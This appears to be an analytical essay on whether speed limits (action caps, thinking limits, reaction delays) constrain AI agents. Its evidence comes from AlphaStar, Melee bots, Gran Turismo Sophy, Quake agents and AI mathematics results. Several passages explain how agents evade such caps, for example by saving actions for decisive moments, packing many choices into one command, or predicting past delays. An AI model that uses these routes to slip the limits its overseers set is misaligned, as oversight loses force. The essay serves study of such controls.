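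One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles made of many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold together from puzzles in which almost none can. No method can do this quickly for every puzzle unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Another manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. It follows that the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x⁷ᐟ⁸. According to Leech and colleagues, this result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took much more than three hours.

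A typing cap would delay the full release more than any single result. If the manuscripts average 30 pages of 3,000 characters, each takes two and a half hours to type, and all 722 take about 75 days without a break. An agent under the cap would have to choose which ones to send first, and it could release the most important result on the first morning.

The cap would also give people more time to read each paper, but the difficulty of the papers may be a bigger problem than lack of time. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help and called its central construction "alien craziness". A computer had already checked the proof, so mathematicians could rely on the theorem before they understood it. There is no such checker for business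 plans or legal advice. Other results were easier to follow. Four Stanford researchers have been reading PSI's proof and are writing a shorter account for experts, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a walkthrough of Claude's operator within days.

### Does quality reduce to speed?

Some of Bostrom's readers reduce quality to speed because a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, but that ability means little in practice. At one operation every ten seconds, without sleep or mistakes, a person would need about 400,000 years to work out one of the chess network's moves. They would also need the network's 270 million parameters, which are available only after somebody has trained it.

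Observers can nevertheless find it hard to tell whether a move came from judgement or from speed. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, yet some of its play seemed so human to Kasparov that he suspected a person was helping. The distinction makes no difference to an opponent, but it matters to anyone trying to limit the machine, because a limit on search speed would have weakened Deep Blue much more than it would weaken the searchless network.

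Speed without judgement achieves little in mathematics. If the text of a proof carries one bit per character, like ordinary English, there are about 10⁶⁶⁰⁰ plausible texts the length of the invariant subspace paper. A machine that had checked a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁰. Fast trial and error is best suited to finding counterexamples, but Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results. Claude's operator is also a counterexample, but it acts on an infinite-dimensional space, so a computer could not have found it by testing cases one at a time.

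Games also have positions where more search is a poor substitute for understanding. In a chess fortress, one side has more pieces but no way to break through. A search that stops after a fixed number of moves still rates that side as ahead, even if it looks a few moves further. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) shows a fortress that its network correctly judges to be a draw, and the network finds the only move that holds the position. In Go, the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading program in 2023 by steering it into a type of position that it misjudged, although the program could calculate far faster than he could.

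Matrix multiplication, a basic operation in much of scientific computing and AI, allows a more exact comparison. The schoolbook method multiplies two n × n matrices in about n³ steps. Since 1969, mathematicians have been finding methods with lower exponents. In October and November 2026, OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, a result that Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. For n = 10,000, that reduces 10¹² steps to about 10⁹, ignoring constant factors, which can be very large. The better method is therefore equivalent to a thousandfold increase in speed at this size, and to a millionfold increase for n = 100 million. No fixed increase in speed can match it at every size, because its advantage grows with n. The theorem also limits what quality can do, since no mind, however clever, can find a method with an exponent below 9/4.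 From there, only faster hardware or more of it will help.

Explaining quality of play by speed is more convincing once training is included. The chess network learned its judgement from 24 years' worth of Stockfish's searching, and AlphaZero learned its own from a vast number of games against itself. In both cases, speed during training improved the quality of later play, and a cap applied to the finished agent comes too late to prevent that.

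### What a limit on thinking would change

None of the mathematical results depended on acting fast, and capping the agents' keystrokes would have delayed the shortest of them by less than an hour. But chess and mathematics suit an agent that acts slowly unusually well, because neither a chess position nor a theorem changes while the agent thinks. An agent can also work on a proof for days without new information from the outside world.

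A limit on thinking would have had more effect, but the effect would have varied widely. If OpenAI's model had run a thousand times slower, its average result would have taken about four months, which is still quick for a problem that people have worked on for twenty years. Slowed by the same factor, PSI's proof could have taken up to eight years. TechSpot reports in *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) that OpenAI solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics earlier in 2026 with 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. A single agent at full speed would need about a hundred years to do the same work, assuming the work could pass from one agent to the next without loss.

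Even limiting the model's reasoning to an advanced typist's pace might not prevent an average result. At three quarters of a word per token, the estimate by Leech and colleagues comes to between 750,000 and 15 million words. At 120 words a minute, the model would take between four days and three months to write them out, but it would still solve problems that had defeated specialists for years.

These figures assume that the model would need as much thinking under the limit as it used without one, but it might need less. OpenAI had no strong reason to economise on an attempt that cost a few hundred dollars, whereas developers working under a limit would train their models to waste fewer tokens, much as Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play without search. How much thinking a discovery requires also depends on the model. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Ten advances in mathematics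 and theoretical computer science* that the tokens needed to find solutions to ten long-standing problems would cost about $2,000 in total. To rule out such discoveries by limiting computation, a regulator would have to set the limit below $200 worth of tokens per problem, and lower it again each time a better model came out.

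## StarCraft II: capping actions per minute

The computer game StarCraft II is a harder test of an action cap than chess or mathematics. The position changes about 22 times a second whether or not anyone acts, so an agent that thinks well but acts slowly can still lose.

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a base and a dozen workers, who gather resources to spend on buildings, technology and an army. A player with no buildings left loses. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is doing. A typical game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions.

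Players call running the economy "macro" and controlling individual units "micro". Speed matters most in micro, and good enough micro can let a smaller army beat a larger one. Suppose ten soldiers fight ten others. A player who pulls back each wounded soldier just before it dies keeps more of them alive, but every rescue takes at least two actions, one to select the soldier and one to move it.

Speed alone does not make a program play well. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, note that some earlier programs issued tens of thousands of actions a minute, while professionals make a few hundred. None of those programs had beaten even a strong amateur.

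### The December 2018 matches

DeepMind's program AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games. Copies of it then played each other for 14 days, giving a single agent up to 200 years of play. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, each 5–0. Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, normally plays Zerg but played Protoss in this match. Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, was one of the ten strongest Protoss players.

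DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), gave the agent's average speed as 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Keys that rapidly repeat a command inflated TLO's figure. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined what the players used their actions for. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa averaged 270. In their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 APM and MaNa reached 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either an order. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, while moving units into MaNa's base, concentrating fire on the weakest defenders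 and lifting others off the ground to disable them, all with exact targeting.

Korzekwa also added pointless key presses in a game against StarCraft's built-in opponent. The extra presses raised Korzekwa's average from 50 APM to 130, and the game went about as well as one without them.

For a fairer comparison, Korzekwa measured the quickest five-second stretches of unusually fast professionals in 15 tournament replays. They often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but usually peaked between 200 and 350 in combat. A few combat peaks were higher, but those included other work, such as ordering new units, and Korzekwa found no clear case of a person exceeding 400 to 450 on combat alone. One player won with a combat peak of only 215. Against MaNa, AlphaStar stayed above 400 APM in combat for five seconds on 14 occasions, and its combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won.

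Korzekwa concluded that this advantage was large enough to substantially influence the match. The measurements are rough, because Korzekwa is not an expert player, judged by eye which actions were part of combat, and used software that could misplace events by a few seconds. They also cannot show whether AlphaStar would have lost without the extra speed. Still, they undermine DeepMind's use of average APM as evidence that speed did not matter.

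### Saving actions for the battle

DeepMind already capped AlphaStar's actions in these matches at 50 in any 5 seconds (600 APM), 100 in 15 seconds (400 APM), 160 in 30 seconds (320 APM) and 300 in a minute. The interface discarded any commands above these limits.

DeepMind had taken the limits from records of human play. But people often act fastest when it matters least, as MaNa did, so a cap based on their overall peaks lets an agent act at speeds in battle that people can't reach there.

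An agent can average fewer APM than a person over a whole game and still act faster in a fight. An agent that averages 180 APM over ten minutes takes 1,800 actions. If it fights for one of those minutes at 500 APM, it has 1,300 actions left for the other nine, or about 144 a minute. A person who averages 270 APM and fights at 300 takes 900 more actions over the game but 200 fewer in the minute of fighting.

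A designer can limit such saving by enforcing the cap over shorter periods. If the decisive moments take up a fraction f of the period, an agent capped at an average rate of a can act at up to a/f during them. With a cap of 180 APM over the whole game and one minute of fighting in every ten, the agent could reach 1,800 APM while fighting. A five-second limit prevents this, but a unit in StarCraft can die in less than a second, and an agent that issued a command at every step of the game could use up 50 actions in just over two seconds. To prevent saving altogether, the period has to be shorter than the shortest moment that matters, and the length of that moment differs from task to task.

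Boing Boing describes a theory from one critic, Pietikäinen, about why the cap was so loose. Pietikäinen suggested that AlphaStar had copied pointless clicking from human games and could not unlearn it. In this account, AlphaStar would have wasted its allowed actions on those clicks under a strict cap, so DeepMind had to set the limit high, and AlphaStar then learned in training to use the spare actions in battle. This is a guess about DeepMind's reasons, but the problem is plausible, and the cap on the next version of AlphaStar avoided it by not counting duplicate actions.

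### A tighter cap and a camera

Vinyals and colleagues limited the later version of AlphaStar to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. It also had to view the map through a camera that showed full details only of the area on screen, and moving the camera counted as an action. Signal delays and computing time added about 110 milliseconds before each action took effect. AlphaStar also decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to notice unexpected events.

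From July 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the European server against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. The final version won 61 of its 90 games. It was rated above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players, with 6,275 points as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. TLO's rating was 6,336. Under the formula Vinyals and colleagues used for these ratings, AlphaStar's expected win rate against him was about 46% as Protoss and 19% as Zerg.

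AlphaStar had therefore gone from beating professionals in ten straight games to playing slightly below the level of one of them. The cap may not be the only cause, because DeepMind had also added the camera, trained the agents for three races instead of one, and let them play on four maps instead of one. The camera alone made a difference in a separate test of agents that had only imitated people, where the version with a camera beat StarCraft's built-in "Elite" opponent in 87% of games and the version without one in 96%.

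Vinyals and colleagues also recorded the speed of AlphaStar and of people in these online games. The game itself reports both total APM and effective APM, which leaves out redundant actions. Each cell gives AlphaStar's figure first and the human figure second:

| Race | Average APM | Average effective APM | Effective APM exceeded 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 205 / 234 | 187 / 165 | 503 / 739 |
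| Terran | 200 / 260 | 183 / 174 | 487 / 671 |
| Zerg | 259 / 317 | 211 / 205 | 655 / 1,259 |

AlphaStar made fewer actions than people but slightly more effective ones. As Protoss, it wasted about 9% of its actions, while people wasted 29%. Its peaks were also much lower. In replays that players believed to be of AlphaStar, Korzekwa saw peaks of no more than 380 APM, which occurred outside combat.

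The online games also revealed weaknesses unrelated to speed. According to Korzekwa, the suspected AlphaStar accounts walled themselves into their own base, crowded their units into dangerous bottlenecks and kept using tactics that were not working. In a live game in January, MaNa had already beaten a camera version of AlphaStar by exploiting similarly poor unit management. With its speed limited, AlphaStar was a very strong player with gaps in its judgement, so its games can't show how a cap would affect an agent with far better judgement than a professional.

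### Training the same agent under different caps

Vinyals and colleagues also ran an ablation to isolate the effect of the cap, training otherwise similar agents with different action caps. To save computation, they used one map and only Protoss-versus-Protoss games, and trained the agents for less time than the full system. They estimated each agent's Elo rating from 11,000 games against a fixed set of test opponents, on a scale where a program that never acts scores zero.

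| Cap, relative to the normal one | Actions allowed per minute | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 26 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 66 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 132 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 264 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 528 | 1,411 |
| No cap | unlimited | 1,392 |

Halving the cap lowered the rating by four points, about as much as chance alone could produce. Cutting it to a quarter lowered the rating by 121 points, and cutting it to a tenth lowered it by 395. On the chess scale, a player 395 points weaker would score about 9% against the stronger one. With the formula that Vinyals and colleagues print for their own ratings, the figure is 27%. The loss is substantial on either scale, even though these agents had trained under their caps and had time to adapt.

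But even the agent limited to 26 actions a minute, roughly one every 2.3 seconds, was rated well above the Elite built-in opponent (603). It was also rated above an agent that had only imitated people (936), although the imitator had the full allowance of actions. An imitation-trained AlphaStar was better than 84% of ranked players online. Nobody tested the slowest agents against people, but these figures suggest that 26 well-chosen actions a minute might beat most of them. What the agent had learned mattered more than its speed. Training at the normal cap without any human data produced a rating of only 149, a far greater loss than taking away 90% of the actions.

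More surprisingly, doubling the cap lowered the score by 129 points, and removing it lowered the score by 148. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent more effort refining small tactics than learning varied strategies.

If an agent has unlimited actions, training may keep improving its battle skills instead of teaching it longer plans. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the system's developers, gives the example of the Banshee, an aircraft that can attack an opponent who has neglected air defence. To use it well, a player must scout the opponent, put up the right series of buildings, produce the aircraft, research a cloak that makes it invisible, and switch the cloak on and off at the right times. Leaving out any step is worse than never trying the plan. An agent that learns by trial and error is unlikely to find the whole sequence by chance, whereas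 slightly better aim in battle helps straight away, and unlimited actions increase the gain from such skills.

This result gives little reason to expect that speed makes agents worse in general. An agent allowed 44 actions in five seconds can do anything it could do with 22, so a perfect optimiser would never do worse against the same opponents under a looser cap. The faster agents were weaker because they hadn't learned in training to make the best use of the extra actions, and longer training or better planning might have fixed that.

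The finding is awkward for anyone who wants a cap to limit what an agent achieves. If Vinyals and colleagues' explanation is right, a moderate cap made the agent stronger by taking away an easy way of winning and pushing training towards better strategy. The normal allowance in this experiment was already close to human speed, and the cap weakened the agent only when it was set to less than half of that allowance.

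### How much one action can contain

A single AlphaStar command can carry a lot of information. It specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, whether to wait for earlier orders to finish, whether to repeat the command, and when AlphaStar will next look at the game. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that there are about 10²⁶ possible commands at each step. If all were equally likely, one command would carry about 86 bits (log₂ 10²⁶).

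Most of the information in an action comes from choosing the units. An agent with 40 soldiers can pick any combination of them, which takes up to 40 bits. Choosing a target point on the 256 × 256 grid that covers the map takes another 16, and choosing among 300 kinds of action takes about 8.

AlphaStar could convey at most about 380 bits per second at 22 commands in five seconds. Zheng and Meister estimate that a professional StarCraft player produces about 10. AlphaStar's human opponents averaged around four actions a second as Protoss, so 10 bits per second is about 2.6 bits per action. The cap held AlphaStar to a human number of commands but allowed each to carry over 30 times as much information as a human player's action.

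The ceiling overstates what AlphaStar sent, because nearly all of the 10²⁶ commands would be useless at any given moment, and a good player's choices are partly predictable. But the difference can matter in a fight. Suppose 12 of the 40 soldiers are wounded and scattered through the army. AlphaStar could pull out exactly those 12 in one action, while a person may need 14 actions to click on each of them, press a key and click on a destination.

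The game's counter only partly corrects for this. The October announcement, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), explains that one agent action can combine a selection, an ability and a target, and can count as up to three actions in the game's APM. The cap of 264 agent actions a minute therefore corresponds to as many as 792 APM, but neither number measures how many separate clicks a person would need to make the selection.

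Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit its freedom to select units anywhere, because it had learned from people. During training, it lost points when its choices differed too much from those of an agent that imitated human games. So this penalty, not the cap, kept its commands simple. The penalty also raised the agent's rating from 1,020 to 1,400 in the ablation experiments, so DeepMind had no reason to drop it. An agent that had advanced beyond human examples would have more to gain from complicated commands, and the cap would not prevent them.

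### What else "human-like" has to mean

Choi argues that the way a program interacts with a game decides which problem it has to solve. Chess without a time limit becomes a matter of brute-force search, and chess with a microsecond per player becomes a contest in writing fast code. By the same reasoning, StarCraft with unlimited clicking is mostly a test of micro. To make it a test of human-style strategy, a designer has to specify much more than the number of actions:

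- Precision. When AlphaStar attacks a unit, it names that unit, so it can never click on the one next to it. When it targets a point on the ground, the grid makes it less accurate than a person within the screen but more accurate outside it.
- Errors. People miss more often when they hurry. AlphaStar's accuracy does not depend on how quickly it acts.
- Attention. The camera limits how much of the map AlphaStar sees in detail at once, but within that area it takes in every unit, and its input can list up to 512 units and buildings.
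- View. AlphaStar reads exact values from a list instead of looking at a picture. The list includes things that people must infer or remember, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades, how soon it can attack again, and units hidden behind others.

Precision and errors help explain why human APM drops in combat. Under Fitts's law, a 1954 finding in psychology, the time needed to hit a target grows with log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. If a soldier is 50 pixels wide and 800 pixels from the cursor, the value is log₂ 32, or 5. A player who needs a tenth of a second for each point on this scale takes half a second to reach the soldier, so they can make at most 120 such clicks a minute. This limit doesn't apply to pressing the same key repeatedly. Korzekwa found that the professional player Serral reached 600 APM for ten seconds partly by holding down a key that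 turned a group of larvae into soldiers.

A designer could make the cap require more time for distant or small targets, which would match human limits more closely than any fixed APM cap. But the agent would also need similar limits on attention, memory and any other ability in which it exceeds people.

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) doubt that such a list can ever be complete. The camera and the cap address unfair differences in what a person and a program can see and do. The person and the program can also differ in how long they have practised, what they were taught beforehand, how much computing power they have, and whether they get tired or afraid. Some differences favour people, who know without training that a cracked wall probably breaks more easily than a sound one. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a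 system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human.

That standard is far too strict for a safety cap, which only has to keep an agent from exceeding people, not make it resemble them. AlphaStar's clumsy handling of bottlenecks made it less human-like without making it more dangerous. But several of the differences Canaan and colleagues describe are also sources of skill. The 200 years of practice and the 971,000 human games that the later version studied helped AlphaStar use its limited actions well. Restricting this training would be a different proposal from capping its speed. Canaan and colleagues also point out that when two people play, better memory or deeper calculation normally counts as skill.

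Korzekwa could not settle on a good APM limit for combat, even though he had a complete record of every command and could replay each battle. For an AI agent in an office, there is no such record and no clear way to tell the equivalent of combat from idle key-switching. A cap based on a fast typist's peak speed might have the same flaw as DeepMind's first cap, because people type fastest when copying familiar phrases and much more slowly when deciding something important.

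### Players, critics and later agents

The criticism in early 2019 was mainly about speed. Scientific American reports that critics considered the December matches unfair because AlphaStar had superhuman speed and precision. Most of the professionals DeepMind quoted were satisfied with the later version. TLO said it felt very fair. He said AlphaStar's control was precise but within what a person could theoretically achieve, and that it no longer noticed everything when he attacked in several places at once. He had advised DeepMind on the limits and was an author of the paper, so his approval is not independent. MaNa, who had lost to the earlier version, said the caps and the camera made for compelling games, though he could still spot weaknesses.

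Limiting AlphaStar's speed did not make it play like a person. Diego Schwimer, a professional player known as Kelazhur, credited it with the reflexes of the best professionals but "strategies and a style that are entirely its own".

Korzekwa, writing before DeepMind had published the details, thought the tighter cap had brought AlphaStar's speed closer to human ability. But people disagreed about whether its speed should be limited. Canaan and colleagues cite Haomiao Huang's argument that AlphaStar should be free to exploit its advantages, since its purpose was to develop methods for real-world problems. An agent that controls a power grid, for example, would be more useful if it could act faster than people. Anyone who deploys an agent because it is useful has the same reason to loosen a cap.

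Later research on the game has often aimed to train agents with less computation. By the end of 2020, StarCraft Commander, an agent from the Chinese company inspir.ai, had beaten professional players at a live event after training with roughly a tenth of AlphaStar's computation. In 2023, another group had language models play through text. The model decided what to build, what to research and when to attack, and ordinary scripts turned its decisions into commands for the units. It took seconds to answer, which is far too slow for micro, but it could still beat the built-in opponent at one of the middle difficulty levels. A cap on the model's decisions would hardly have affected it, because it made so few, and the scripts could still have issued commands at any speed.

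## Fighting, shooting and racing games: imposing human reaction times

A reaction delay makes each action take effect late but, unlike an action cap, doesn't limit how often an agent acts. An agent that issues 30 commands a second with a 200-millisecond delay always has six commands that haven't taken effect yet and that it can no longer change. AlphaStar had both limits at once, so its games don't show the effect of a delay alone.

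How much a delay hampers an agent depends on how often it must see the result of one action before choosing the next. The agent in the insurance office could type its whole script without looking at the screen, so a quarter-second delay would make it finish a quarter of a second later. In a fighting game, the opponent can attack at any moment, so the delay affects every exchange.

### A queue of pending actions

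In 2017, students from MIT and New York University built Phillip, a program that plays the 2001 Nintendo fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee. It typically reacted in 33 milliseconds, about six times as fast as a person. According to NVIDIA's *Self-Taught AI Bot Beat Professional Players at Super Smash Bros* (2017), Phillip played ten professionals at a tournament and knocked out each of them more often than they knocked it out.

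In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) tested how well such an agent would play with human reaction times. Melee shows 60 frames a second, so each frame lasts about 17 milliseconds. The average person takes about 250 milliseconds, or 15 frames, to react to something they see. Firoiu and colleagues took 200 milliseconds, or 12 frames, as the fastest plausible human reaction.

The delay comes from a queue between the agent and the game. Each new action joins the back of the queue while the game carries out the one at the front, so every action takes effect d steps after the agent chose it. The agent sees the current state of the game and all the actions in the queue.

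In principle, the state and the queue are all the information the agent needs, but the delay gives it far more situations to learn about. It has to learn a good action for each combination of a game state and a queue, rather than for each state alone. If A is the set of available actions and d is the length of the queue, the number of situations grows by a factor of |A|ᵈ. For example, 30 available actions and a queue of six give 30⁶, or 729 million, versions of every state.

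Firoiu and colleagues first trained agents on six Atari games with delays from 0 to 333 milliseconds, for 200 million frames each. Longer delays significantly lowered scores in every game except Ms. Pac-Man, where the results were mixed. In Melee, they trained agents for a day against the game's own computer opponent, and delays of up to 250 milliseconds slowed the agents' learning and lowered their final scores.

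These agents had trained under their delays from the start, so the losses don't come from slowing them down suddenly. But the losses reflect how much harder it is to learn with a delay in a fixed amount of practice, rather than how well it is possible to play with one. In a game without randomness, a perfect player could calculate exactly what the situation would be when each action took effect, so the delay would not hurt its play after the first fraction of a second.

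### Predicting where an action will land

People cope with their own slow reactions in a similar way. In an illusion called the flash-lag effect, they see a moving object where they expect it to be rather than where it was when the light left it. This kind of anticipation helps them return a tennis serve even though their movements are slow to start.

Firoiu and colleagues gave their agent a learned model, P, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. If ŝ₀ is the state the agent sees and a₀, a₁ and so on are the pending actions, oldest first, the agent calculates

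ŝᵢ₊₁ = P(ŝᵢ, aᵢ)

once for each pending action. After d rounds, it has an estimate of the state in which its new action will take effect, and it chooses an action for that state.

If the agent's character is standing still and the queue contains a jump followed by a kick, the model predicts a character kicking in mid-air. The agent then only has to learn what to do next in mid-air, rather than learning separately what each of the 729 million possible queues means for a character that is standing still.

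The model has to handle both gradual and sudden changes. A character's position usually changes only slightly from one step to the next, but its animation, one of more than 300, can switch at once from running to being stunned. One part of the model therefore adjusts the old state, another generates a new one from scratch, and a third sets how much of each to use for every feature.

Against the game's own opponent, which is easy to exploit, prediction made the agent do slightly worse for the same training time, because the predictive model takes time to run and train. But when the agents trained against each other with a delay of four steps, the one that predicted all four beat those that predicted two or none by a wide margin.

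Firoiu and colleagues then tested their agents against Professor Pro, the best player in the United Kingdom and ranked 41st internationally. Each step lasted about 33 milliseconds.

| Delay | Steps predicted | Days of training | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps (200 ms) | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 steps (200 ms) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 steps (233 ms) | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The agent with prediction did better than the one without it, after less than half the training time. But this result comes from very few games. Even if the two agents with a 200-millisecond delay were equally good, there would be about a 15% chance that the one with prediction got all three wins. The matches between agents are stronger evidence that prediction helps.

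Prediction also has to be fast. An agent with a delay of nine steps, or 300 milliseconds, couldn't play people because it had to run the model nine times for each action, with less than four milliseconds for each run, and fell behind the game. Faster hardware would solve this, so an agent that thinks faster can compensate for a longer delay. A designer who wants to prevent this would have to limit thinking speed as well.

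Later work on Melee has mostly pursued other questions. The *Project Nabla writeup* (2022) describes a project that left out delay, although it notes that many players consider an AI fair only if its reactions are comparable to a person's. *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*, by vladfi1, describes a successor to Phillip that first imitates recorded human games and then improves by playing against itself. Hamelink (2025), in *Transfer Learning on Character Matchups in Super Smash Bros. Melee*, also trained agents on human games and tested them against the game's strongest built-in opponent. Hamelink reports that an earlier agent of this kind, by Eric Gu, beat that opponent in about 95% of games. The built-in opponent is much weaker than a professional, so this result provides little evidence about human-like delay, and the 2018 matches against Professor Pro remain the more direct test.

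Imitating people may slow an agent's reactions even without a queue. In the recordings, people respond to an attack about a fifth of a second after it begins, so an agent that copies them learns to respond at about that time too. But if it later trains by playing to win, it may lose this human timing, because faster reactions will help it win more games.

### Racing on a track that doesn't move

Racing alone against the clock is much more predictable than a fight, because the track doesn't change and the car responds to the controls the same way each time. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that Sony AI built for a realistic PlayStation racing game. Sophy chose its steering, throttle and braking ten times a second and reacted in about 23 to 30 milliseconds.

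One referee objected in Nature's *Peer Review File* that Sophy's rate of ten decisions a second did not make the comparison with people fair, because "frequency in decisions is not the same as latency". The referee wanted to see how Sophy would perform with a 250-millisecond delay. Wurman and colleagues retrained it with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds on the Lago Maggiore track, and all three versions set superhuman lap times.

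Wurman and colleagues don't give a lap time for each delay, but other results suggest that the delays slowed Sophy only slightly. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* gives Sophy's best time over 200 laps without an added delay as 114.071 seconds and its average as 114.208. The best human time was 114.181, by Valerio Gallo. If the delayed versions beat Gallo's time, their best laps were at most about 0.11 seconds (0.1%) slower than Sophy's best without a delay. Sophy's lead over people was smaller on this track than on the other two in the study, so even a modest slowdown would have put it behind Gallo.

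At 200 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 metres in a quarter of a second. Sophy could act early because it received an exact map of roughly the next six seconds of track, along with the car's speed and the load on each tyre. Wurman and colleagues kept the same network design and learning method for the delayed versions, so ordinary training was enough to compensate for the delay, without a separate model like the one in Melee.

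Sophy's lead also came largely from how it took the corners. Emily Jones, one of the drivers who raced against its times, noticed that she braked later than Sophy for the first corner, but Sophy left the corner faster and reached the next one ahead of her. A reaction delay doesn't remove the advantage of a better route through a corner. Wurman and colleagues also tried rates from 5 to 60 actions a second and found no substantial gain above 10.

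Other drivers are harder to predict than a track. When Sophy trained only against copies of itself, it was badly prepared for people, who may brake a fraction of a second earlier before a difficult corner. An agent following close behind could run into them. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained Sophy against a wider range of opponents.

In October 2021, a team of four Sophy cars beat four of the world's best players by 104 points to 52, with no delay added to Sophy's reactions. Wurman and colleagues argue in their reply to the referee that reaction time matters less in racing than in "twitch games", where players depend on reflexes. The lap times support this for a car alone on the track, but they don't show whether Sophy would have won the team races with human reactions.

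### Aim, stamina and other remaining advantages

In Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena, each team tries to take the other's flag and carry it back to its own base. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play it from the screen image, on maps that changed from game to game (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018).

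The agents were faster and more accurate than people. On average, they tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after it came into view, while people took 559 milliseconds. The agents hit with 80% of their attempts, compared with 48% for people.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested how much response speed mattered by interfering with the agents' ability to fire, without retraining them, in games against a team of scripted opponents. Slowing the average response to 375 milliseconds did not change the agents' win rate. At 448 milliseconds, it fell to 85%.

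This limit was much milder than delaying everything the agents saw, because they could still steer, dodge and chase without any extra delay. Even at 448 milliseconds, they were quicker to tag than people. They also had not trained with the slower response, so the fall to 85% may overstate how much it would hurt them once they adapted.

In a better test, DeepMind later trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. *Capture the Flag* reports that these agents still outperformed the human participants, and that strong human players won only 21% of their games against them.

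Fast reactions may matter less in this game than they seem to. Among the people Jaderberg and colleagues tested, strong players did not respond significantly faster than average ones. Players also have to find their way through an unfamiliar map, remember where the flags are and work with a teammate. The undelayed agents had a weakness in these other skills. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, two professional game testers learned to beat them consistently by mapping the agents' usual routes and avoiding those routes. When the maps changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games.

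A delay also doesn't remove an agent's advantage in stamina. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) describes agents built for duels in Blade & Soul, an online role-playing game. The researchers delayed the agents' decisions by an average of 230 milliseconds to match professional players' reactions. They also trained three styles of agent by changing the rewards. The aggressive agent lost points for letting time pass or staying far from its opponent, while the defensive agent's rewards gave more weight to its own health.

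Each style played 1,000 games against another program that had trained without any rewards for style, and a smaller number against five professionals:

| Style | Average length of a game | Win rate against the program | Record against professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 67 seconds | 59.5% | 11–1 |
| Balanced | 92 seconds | 63.8% | 5–7 |
| Defensive | 180 seconds | 63.2% | 5–5 |

Of the three agents, the aggressive one was the least successful against a program and by far the most successful against people. Oh and colleagues learned in interviews that players often need short breaks between exchanges, which the aggressive agent didn't allow because it attacked continuously. A program doesn't get tired, which would explain why the same style did less well against one.

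The professionals could choose how many practice games to play against each style, and the samples are small. At the public event, the three styles together won three matches and lost four. Oh and colleagues didn't report matches against professionals without the delay, so it's unclear how much the delay weakened the agents. Still, the results show that an agent with roughly human reactions can wear people down by never pausing.

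Oh and colleagues also found that acting less often could help an agent learn. A character moves only a short distance in a tenth of a second, so a single decision about movement has little effect. An agent that chose a new movement at every step never learned to move better than randomly. When the researchers made it keep each movement for a second, it reacted more slowly to some events but learned to approach and retreat. It could still choose an attack or a defence ten times a second.

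### Why surprises are harder to recover from

A delay hurts an agent's play most when an event is unpredictable and ends before the agent can respond. Suppose an opponent in a fighting game can attack high or low, and each attack lands ten frames after it begins. An agent that reacts within a frame or two sees which attack is coming and blocks it every time. With a delay of 12 frames, it has to choose its block before it sees the attack. If the opponent chooses at random, even a perfect agent blocks only half the attacks.

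If the attack takes 20 frames, the agent has eight frames to spare and can block every attack again. The delay therefore removes the agent's advantage only for events that are fast and hard to foresee. The agent can recover some of that advantage by predicting its opponent, because people rarely act at random. Against someone who attacks high 70% of the time, an agent that has detected this pattern can block 70% of the attacks by always blocking high.

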